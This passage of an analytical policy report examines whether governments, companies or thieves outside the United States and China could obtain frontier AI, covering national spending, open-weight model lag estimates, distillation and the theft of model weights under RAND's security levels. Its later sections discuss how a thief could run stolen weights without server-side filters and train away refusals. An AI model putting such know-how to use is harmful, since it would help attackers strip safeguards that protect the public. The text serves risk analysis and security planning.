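Few governments are spending on this scale. CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects began in April 2026 with 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions and has since grown by about a third. According to CNAS, the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed government investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Elsewhere the disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. By the arithmetic above, that sum would keep a country about two years behind the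 frontier for only one year. Even this estimate is generous, because CNAS's totals include announced spending as well as money already spent, and most of the projects are data centres or computing schemes rather than models.

Very rich individuals can draw on more than their personal fortunes because investors trust them with money. Musk's SpaceX raised $86 billion in its public share sale in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. That would pay for two years of Anthropic's computing at the current rate of spending.

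A promising company can also borrow before it has much income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The largest loan, of $34.5 billion, pays for chips. Broadcom, which helps make those chips and profits from selling them, guaranteed $30 billion of the loan. Most of the guaranteed part carries 5.75 per cent interest, while lenders wanted 8.5 per cent on the riskiest part, which had no guarantee. A foreign start-up is unlikely to find a chip supplier willing to guarantee its debt, but its government could do so instead.

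An outsider would find it harder to match the leaders' income from customers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent only $2.4 billion of it on running its models for paying customers. The rest covered so much of its research that it had an operating loss of just $693 million for the half-year, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Anthropic therefore develops frontier AI at almost no net cost to its investors, apart from what it has promised to pay for future capacity. A government that trained an equally expensive model for its ministries and army would have to cover nearly the whole bill from taxes every year.

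### What Musk and Meta got for their money

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it had carried out the largest known training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the resulting model, Grok 4, learned from more data in its initial training than any other model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had found through years of experiments.

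The company kept going and had joined the leading group by July 2026, so money did buy Musk a place near the top, but it didn't bring him enough customers. In May, SpaceXAI agreed to let Anthropic use its Colossus 1 data centre, which has roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). An analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, told Axios for *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that Grok had never gained enough users to use the site's full capacity.

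At first SpaceXAI seemed to be keeping its larger site, Colossus 2, for its own models. By June, the programmer Simon Willison noted, Anthropic had booked part of that site too, and Google had also bought capacity from SpaceXAI. The original agreements were worth $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison quotes. Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, which Tom's Hardware expects in December. That is close to Anthropic's total monthly computing bill in the third quarter.

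For now, the owner of the world's largest AI data centre earns money by helping a competitor stay ahead of it. Leicht reads the arrangement as a sign that companies near the frontier see no business case for being second-best. But the rent would come to about $37 billion a year, which Musk could spend on a serious attempt at a better Grok. Either side can also end the deal with 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire early next year.

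Meta had more advantages than any newcomer could expect. It has a very profitable advertising business, years of AI research and a huge stock of chips, although Epoch AI thinks its superintelligence lab probably wasn't the largest user of compute among the leading laboratories in 2025. Meta reached the leading group in July, but it built Muse, the personal assistant it launched in late summer, on models below the frontier.

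Big Technology had expected this to make the product fail, but its article *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse* found that the product worked well anyway, although fewer than a million people used it each day. Meta's Muse Spark model costs about an eighth as much as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for input text and about a twelfth as much for output text. Customers were also moving towards cheaper models. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, found that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53 to 45 per cent between early August and early September.

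This is some evidence against Leicht's view that second place doesn't pay. But one month is a short period, and a model that sells for a tenth of the leader's price needs about ten times the usage to bring in the same revenue for the next training run.

Both companies also had advantages that a foreign government would lack. They could recruit from the same pool of engineers as the leaders, and they didn't need an export licence to buy Nvidia's chips. If their spending got them close to first place but not into it, an outsider with the same money should expect to do somewhat worse.

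### What national programmes have produced

No government outside the United States and China has a model near the frontier. By June 2026, CNAS's index listed 21 projects to train a national model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. The index doesn't give test scores for national models, so they are hard to rank.

A consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, one of South Korea's best efforts, from scratch on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the chip time would cost $4 million to $5 million. The model has 519 billion weights, of which it uses 33 billion at a time, and it was trained on about 10 trillion fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb is six calculations per active weight for each fragment, which puts the total at about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations. Training Grok 4 took about 250 times as many.

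Gulf states have spent much more, but mostly on things other than frontier models. Abu Dhabi's government is backing a $3.54 billion cloud project with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to run public services as well as train models. None of the Emirates' Falcon models is close to the leaders. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN plans more data centre capacity than its models would suggest, and renting it out may prove a better business than building models, as it has for Musk.

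Japan's Noetra project is still at the planning stage. It would have 27,500 chips, an eighth as many as Colossus 1, although they should be newer and faster. France's Mistral, a private company with customers, has succeeded in making open models that other countries build on. Its models tie with Google's as the second most common base for other countries' national models, after Meta's Llama. Switzerland never tried to compete at the frontier with its Apertus model.

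This record shows what governments produce on small budgets, so it doesn't prove that they can't build frontier AI. None of these countries is known to have spent even a billion dollars on training a single model, and A.X K1 probably cost less to train than a short stretch of motorway costs to build. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations. That is surely right, but the xAI case is better evidence about what a handful of very rich nations could do.

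### What holds each kind of outsider back

Even the leading AI companies are short of chips, though not of money. CNAS says chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing this year, and Anthropic told investors that demand for its models consistently exceeds the computing it has.

A latecomer faces the same shortage, and existing buyers have already placed their orders. Anthropic commits to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion, some for chips that suppliers will deliver as late as 2031. If a government approved a frontier programme tomorrow, much of the next few years' production would already be sold. Every outsider would therefore face delays, even one with unlimited funds and a friendly government in Washington.

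A slump in demand for AI could change that quickly. Several of Anthropic's contracts are hard to exit, but its agreement with SpaceXAI isn't. If demand fell, the owners of finished data centres full of chips might need new tenants, and a sovereign wealth fund with cash could get in months computing capacity that would normally take years to build.

The Gulf states have money, land and power, but they are short of skilled people and of chips, which they need American permission to buy. Land and power matter more than electricity's small share of the total cost implies, because sites with a large grid connection, permits and equipment are hard to find. Anthropic's data centre partners spread their work over five sites for this reason.

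France, Japan and South Korea have engineers but haven't committed nearly enough money. If they did, they would then face the chip shortage. Smaller and poorer states lack almost everything they would need, and no criminal or armed group could build a frontier model.

Companies and rich individuals in the United States can get chips, as Musk showed, but they lack know-how and customers. Know-how comes partly from hiring, but it also depends on compute. Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed the history of algorithmic advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A brilliant team with a small cluster may therefore be unable to tell which of its ideas would work at full scale. However, this finding applies to discovering new methods, and a latecomer can often use a method that someone else has already tested.

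A developer outside the United States and China could settle much of this argument by training a model from scratch, without using the leaders' outputs, that scores within a few points of the best model on an independent index. It would need to repeat this with its next two releases, because one strong model can be followed by a weaker position: Moonshot came within three points of the leader in July, but its newer model was well behind again by December. Repeating the result would show that the developer could obtain new chips and cover rising costs.

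A failure to reach the frontier would be evidence about what money can buy only if the attempt had been well funded. At current costs, a government that spent $10 billion a year on computing for model development, and raised that sum as the leaders raised theirs, should stay within about six months of them. If it was still a year behind after three years, it would have to be lacking something that money can't quickly buy.

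## How far behind are the models anyone can copy?

An outsider can download an open-weight model instead of paying to train one, but these models are weaker than the leading developers' best. Estimates published in 2026 put the best open models two to ten months behind the best closed ones.

### What the measurements found

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single capabilities index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The comparison was generous to open models, because the researchers resampled the scores many times and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright,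 the average lag grew to six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by task length instead. The nonprofit METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted trend lines to METR's data and found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones.

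*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open model and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95, and Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December, was 175.

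Two groups have measured cyber skills separately. AISI gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, from beginner level to problems for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On longer exercises in simulated company networks, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. From these two results, AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It gives the longer exercises less weight because it has only a few. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a new index of cyber skills.

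The longest estimate comes from tests with secret questions. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, sets score thresholds on each of 17 tests, usually five percentage points apart. It then measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with secret questions.

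| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many tests, averaged over every day | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter comparison |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed half the time | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Index of many tests, on the day of release | 64 days |
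| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 9 public and 8 private tests | 4 to 6 months public, 8 to 10 private |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far behind a single model is can vary widely depending on the test. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's composite index. AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, put it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

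Raschka's figures measure the lag on the day an open model is released, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was already 93 days behind by 3 December. Its predecessor, K3, was 95 days behind when it came out in late July. If no other open model overtook K3 before November, the lag reached about 195 days just before K3.1 Pro replaced it and averaged about 145 days over that period. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between releases, which helps explain why it is so much longer than Raschka's 64 days.

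Test scores can also make open models look better than they are. Developers can raise a score on a public test by training on similar questions, or on the test itself if they fail to remove it from their data. Epoch AI thinks the makers of open models do this more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half, and says the gap in everyday work is probably larger still.

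Some evidence for that suspicion comes from how people use the models. Agent Arena ranks models by how they perform in real work sessions, including whether users confirm that a task is finished. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that, after more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but only thirteenth overall. The test results ITHome printed with the release are also uneven. K3.1 Pro almost equalled Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work (65.7 per cent against 66.4) but scored much lower on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions (39.4 against 60.9).

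The figure of eight to ten months may be somewhat too high, because some errors make open models look further behind than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through independent hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one of the private mathematics tests, which may have raised its models' scores.

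These estimates all leave out models that companies haven't released. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, outsiders are three months further behind than the published lag suggests. That matters most to a government worried about what the laboratory or its home state could do with the model.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that a lag between release dates doesn't measure how long a skilled attacker needs to obtain an adequate substitute, since the attacker may not need an open model. It also doesn't measure the time until an attack happens or a defence is in place.

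A reasonable estimate is that open models are four to six months behind the frontier on work that resembles the public tests. The lag is probably longer on unfamiliar problems, perhaps as much as eight to ten months, because an open model's practice on similar questions helps less there.

### Turning months into capability

How much a lag in months matters depends on how fast the leading models are improving. If the length of task they can handle doubles every *D* months, and open models are *L* months behind, the leading models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. Mozilla puts *L* at 4.4 months and *D* at 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. At that ratio, when the leading model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, the best open model succeeds at half of tasks that take about seven hours.

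Cyber skills have been improving faster than that. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

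Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. They solved almost all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of the models' abilities. The last column of the table shows, as an illustration, what would follow if the doubling time had fallen to three months.

| Lag behind the leader | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
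|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 7 months | 2.3 times | 2.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 10 months | 3.4 times | 4.4 times | 10.1 times |

Epoch AI puts the lag in cyber at six to seven months, and AISI puts the doubling time for task length at 4.7 months. Together, these figures imply that the leading model can handle tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as an open model can. If an open model can reliably do tasks that take an expert four hours, the leader can do tasks that take about ten or eleven. If the doubling time were half as long, the ratio would be squared.

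The formula assumes that both kinds of model improve smoothly, but they improve in jumps. A modest ratio can also hide an important threshold. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 software flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

### How much of the catching up is copying

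Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, works best when the developer also collects the reasoning or steps behind those answers. The developer discards answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run, and trains its own model on the rest. The weaker model learns from worked solutions it might otherwise have needed a lot of trial and error to find. But it learns mainly about the subjects the questions covered, and its developer must already have a capable model to start from.

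American companies and officials have accused several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Besides Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said in a joint advisory on 8 September that Moonshot had extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Mozilla called the claim "asserted, and unshown", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Anthropic competes with these developers and Mozilla promotes open models, so both have an interest in the answer.

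The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. By Raschka's count, Fable 5 became available around 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to collect answers and use them in the last stage of training, but probably too short to train a 2.8-trillion-weight model from scratch. Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for longer.

The AI blogger thezvi reaches a similar conclusion in *On Kimi K3*. He thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped, but far from fully explains K3's performance. K3 was the largest open model yet, which accounts for many of its gains, and its score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He estimates that it was at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six, with a smaller gap in the later stages of training than in the initial one. Distillation should produce that pattern,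 because it mostly helps with the later stages.

K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be another sign of distillation, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. This is somewhat plausible for cybersecurity, since American companies' safeguards block many of the answers that someone copying their models would want, but less so for mathematics, where the companies sell answers without such restrictions. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into both subjects.

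Skill and experience are the main alternative explanation. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the Interconnects newsletter, which follows open models closely, says the simplest reason for Z.ai's success is that the company is very good at its work. Z.ai has been building its GLM series since 2021, longer than almost anyone else has worked on a single line of models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe a mixture of skill and distillation. One laboratory makes an advance and sells it, and rivals work out what it did and reproduce it. Distillation speeds this up, but the writers expect rivals to succeed eventually without it.

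If distillation helps open models a lot, they should be furthest behind in skills that the leaders don't sell to everyone. Epoch AI does estimate a longer lag for cyber skills than for general ability. But CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a model from February in cyber skills but only one from December overall. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some time and money, but nobody has shown how many months it takes off the lag.

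### Who can run the copy

The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how precisely each one is stored. At two bytes per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to 1.4 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's compressed file is 1.56 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding K3 would take 20 of them, with almost no memory left to run it.

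Running it well takes more. The makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, say it needs at least eight of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips, and several machines if it will have many users. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for K3, which Mozilla describes as open but says most people who have a copy can't run.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at roughly $40,000. Denain and Wu assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for older Nvidia chips, which is a reasonable starting point. The table applies these prices to three sizes of machine, assuming eight chips to a server. The last column shows how far the best open model for each machine trailed the leader on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September, when the leader scored about 63.

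| Hardware | Price of the chips | Rent per hour | Rent per year | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | $40,000 | $2 | $17,500 | 23 |
| One server (8 chips) | $320,000 | $16 | $140,000 | 10 |
| 64 chips | $2.6 million | $128 | $1.1 million | 3 |

These prices are only a guide. Chips are scarce this year, so a small customer may have to pay more, and each extra dollar per hour adds about $560,000 to the annual rent for 64 chips. Some models also need newer chips than the H100. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single chip only if that chip has at least 180 gigabytes of memory. Buyers must also pay for servers, networking, electricity and staff.

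Even so, a criminal group could afford the roughly $6,000 it would cost to rent 64 chips for a weekend at these rates, if it found a company willing to rent to it. An individual with one chip can run only a much weaker model. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

The lag therefore depends on the hardware a user has. The usual estimates of about four months are for the best open model running on a large cluster, and someone with one server or one chip is further behind. A ministry that plans to use open models as a fallback should test the ones its own machines can run, because Kimi K3's scores are of little use to a ministry with only one server.

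Most users avoid the problem by paying a hosting company for each use. At the prices AISI compared, a long cyber exercise cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a hosting company has much the same power over its customers as the seller of a closed model, except that customers can move the same model to another host.

Running a model also takes people who know how. When Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about their difficulties with open models, 23 per cent named the complexity of setting the models up and serving more users. Computing costs were the most common difficulty, at 27 per cent, and only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough.

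### What could widen or close the gap

Several people have predicted that open models will soon catch up. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. But on that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. Mozilla's fitted doubling time is 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

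Cloutier and colleagues give a reason to distrust such extrapolations. They divide the history of language models into three eras: larger models, models that reason at length, and now agents that carry out long tasks. A closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era, and open models gradually close the gap. A trend line drawn while open models are catching up will always reach zero, and will be wrong as soon as a laboratory makes the next jump. But they also find that in each new era, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model. Early this year, however, Interconnects called the gap steady at about six months, and *How far behind are open models* finds that it has grown since January 2025.

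An end to Chinese open releases would have the most immediate effect. On 3 December, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had kept their models closed, the lag would have been about three months longer and would have kept growing until an American or European developer released a better open model.

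Chinese companies may have reasons of their own to publish less. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The same concern could justify a longer delay for a more capable model. Moonshot told investors in July that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by thezvi. Shareholders might want the company to sell access to its best model rather than give the weights away.

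The American leaders could widen the gap by selling their best models to fewer customers, which would make distillation harder. Size could also become an obstacle, as thezvi doubts that Moonshot can soon repeat its last large increase in model size. With each increase, fewer of the people who download a model can run it.

The lag could shrink if progress at the frontier slowed, if the next big advance turned out to be easy to reproduce, or if American companies published stronger models, as Amazon has begun to do. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights over the summer and decided against it.

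Existing estimates are slow to show such changes, because they count only the gaps that open models have already closed. If the leaders pulled far ahead tomorrow, the new gap wouldn't be counted until an open model caught up. A better method is to choose a closed model now and time how long open models take to match it. Claude Fable 5.2 reached a score of 368 on Raschka's scale in November. If an open model reaches that score by March, the lag will still be about four months. If none has done so by July 2027, the lag will have grown to at least seven months. Researchers should repeat this with private tests and with models that fit on one server, since those results could be quite different.

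## Could a capable attacker steal a frontier model?

Outsiders have no legitimate way to get the weights of today's best closed models, and open models match them only months later. Stealing the weights would cost as much as an intelligence operation, rather than the billions of dollars needed to develop such a model. Whether anyone could do it depends on the thief's skill and the company's defences, which experts usually compare on a scale that RAND published in 2024.

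### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five classes by the attackers' money, skill and infrastructure. Each class has a matching security level. A company at level 3, for example, can probably stop attacks in the third class and the two below it.

| Security level | Attacks it should probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers with no particular target |
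| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Many intelligence agencies and the leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest cyber powers, when they want something badly |

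A state's class depends on its motivation as well as its skill. The strongest cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but they rarely attempt the fifth, which requires a dedicated team and immense resources for a single target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes fifth-class attackers as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

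RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies. They saw a wide gap between classes of attacker. For one kind of attack, RAND puts an amateur's chance of success below 20 per cent and the strongest state's above 80 per cent. These figures describe one step of a longer operation against an average technology company, so they aren't the odds of stealing a frontier model. The experts agreed much less about states' capabilities than about criminals'.

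### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of RAND's security benchmarks. Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to its account in Daily Sabah. RAND doesn't certify companies and describes its benchmarks as guidance, so the rating is one assessor's judgement and another might disagree.

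A rating just below level 3 means weaker security than news coverage suggested. The coverage took it to mean that the companies can keep out criminals but not capable states, which is a fair description of level 3, but RAND's level 2 makes no provision for insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at level 3, according to Sehjal Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

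Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws, and said no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. The company listed ten protective measures but redacted caveats on six of them, so outside readers can't tell how well they work.

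After the Financial Times report, Anthropic said defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the statements Protothema reported.

A company's level can also fall even if its defences stay the same, because the level depends on what attackers can do. Anthropic (2026) said in its September threat report that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers. If so, some groups that RAND would have put in the second class two years ago may now belong in the third. AI also helps defenders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues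 in its own systems.

Anthropic still expects the balance to shift towards attackers, because it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies and thinks models' capabilities are improving faster than defences. The company is also closing other routes to its models by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder. These measures could slow the spread of capability to most outsiders, but they make theft more attractive to the most capable attackers.

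### Whether it has already happened

Neither the Financial Times nor Anthropic has reported a theft of weights from a leading closed model. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have succeeded. In April, contractors at outside firms gained unauthorised access to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They never obtained the weights, so Anthropic was able to cut off their access, and did so within 90 minutes of finding out.

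RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases involved a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both companies had already shared the weights with outsiders, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a thief could break into a company that doesn't share its weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public. State intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone notices. The company also keeps its own copy after a theft, so there is no missing file to alert it. The best chance of catching the thief is during the copying, because several terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed.

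### Which outsiders could do it

If the companies' security is at level 3, a thief needs only the capability of RAND's fourth class of attackers, which includes many of the world's intelligence agencies. Far more countries could therefore attempt to steal a frontier model than could build one.

North Korea is probably among them. RAND cites a 2015 BBC report of an allegation that the regime spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. That is roughly a tenth to a fifth of the $3.7 billion the US Defense Department budgeted for such operations in 2020, and North Korean wages are far lower. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, one of the largest thefts in history. But stealing money from an exchange doesn't prove it could break into a leading AI company, which may have stronger defences.

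The best-known operation attributed to Israel, the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, is closer to the fifth class. The attackers tailored it to a single, heavily protected site. Most experts believe Israel and the United States built it, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. But if they are right, Israel had help from the United States, whose companies it would now be stealing from.

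The two countries also have very different motives. Israel can buy American models and chips, so it would risk a great deal by stealing something it can mostly get legally. North Korea can't buy either and is already under heavy sanctions, so it has less to lose by stealing a model, but it has few chips to run one on.

A rich state without strong hackers of its own could hire some. In 2021, three former members of the US military or intelligence agencies agreed to pay more than $1.6 million to resolve US charges over hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. A country that hosts a frontier company's data centres could also use state power to get at the weights, which requires no hacking skill. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use such power against targets on their own soil. This complicates Forethought's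 proposal that middle powers host data centres for frontier companies, because each host would have to convince the companies that its security services would leave the machines alone.

Private groups would gain less from hiring hackers. RAND explains that states develop tools and infrastructure once and use them in many operations, so each new attack costs them relatively little. A criminal group or a billionaire would have to pay for much of that preparation for a single theft. With hired specialists, such a group might reach the top of the third class, but probably not reliably the fourth.

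An insider would be more useful, since an employee with authorised access is already past many of the defences. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. States can also try to place their own people inside a company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a fraudulent employment scheme run from North Korea, although it isn't evidence that any North Korean worker came close to accessing a frontier model's weights. A private group would more likely have to bribe or threaten an existing employee. Whether that would be enough depends on how many employees can copy the weights without anyone else's help, and Anthropic now requires two people to approve access to them.

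### What the thief would have

Someone with stolen weights could run the model without the developer watching. Many safeguards on commercial models are separate programs on the company's servers that screen questions and answers, and they wouldn't come with the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, differ only in these programs. The stolen model would still refuse whatever the developer had trained it to refuse, but the thief could train those refusals away, as with an open-weight model.

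The thief would also need to know how the model is put together, though RAND thinks it might be possible to infer this from the weights. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that knowledge of the training methods is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A thief who took only the weights would not have the staff who know how to make the next model.

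A stolen model would also soon lose its advantage over open models, which anyone can download for free. Open models are four to seven months behind frontier models in cyber skills, so a thief who took two months to copy a newly released model and set it up would have two to five months before open models caught up.

A thief could do better than that in two ways. One is to stay in the network and take each new model as it appears, which is possible if intrusions really do go unnoticed for years. The other is to steal a model that nobody can buy, which would put the thief ahead of every paying customer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had trained a stronger model for internal use.

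A state with plenty of compute would gain the most from stealing a model. It could run thousands of copies across its economy and armed forces, and use the stolen model to train its own. Anthropic now rewrites some of Fable 5's intermediate text and summarises its reasoning before customers see either, to make distillation (training another model on its output) less useful. A state with the weights could see that text in full and collect as many answers as its chips could produce, so the theft would help it long after the stolen model was out of date. But a Gulf state with that much compute depends on American chips, and could lose its supply if the US government found out.

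A state with only a small cluster would get a valuable tool for a few specialists, such as a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. North Korea might benefit more from trading a copy to a friendly state for chips or money, since it would still have its own copy.

Criminals have much less use for a stolen frontier model. Free models and commercial accounts are good enough for most fraud and ransomware, and stealing from a leading AI company would attract several intelligence agencies. Extortion might be the most profitable use, since a company would pay a great deal to keep its weights private. If it refused to pay and the criminals published the weights, anyone with enough chips could run the model, and defenders would lose the months they normally have to prepare.

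### The price of better security

Measures that make weights harder to steal also hinder the people who work on them. Rosen says that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow research. Protecting research secrets from the most capable states would be even more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Researchers who can't discuss their results freely will take longer to improve on them.

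This spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reassigned some researchers, and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The work included cutting the number of accounts with standing access to weights. In 2024, RAND had recommended restricting access to weights and thought companies could do it within a year.

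On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November. The delay of at least six weeks is partly to protect the weights and partly to work on making the model behave as intended. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. The delay is about a third of open models' average lag behind the frontier.

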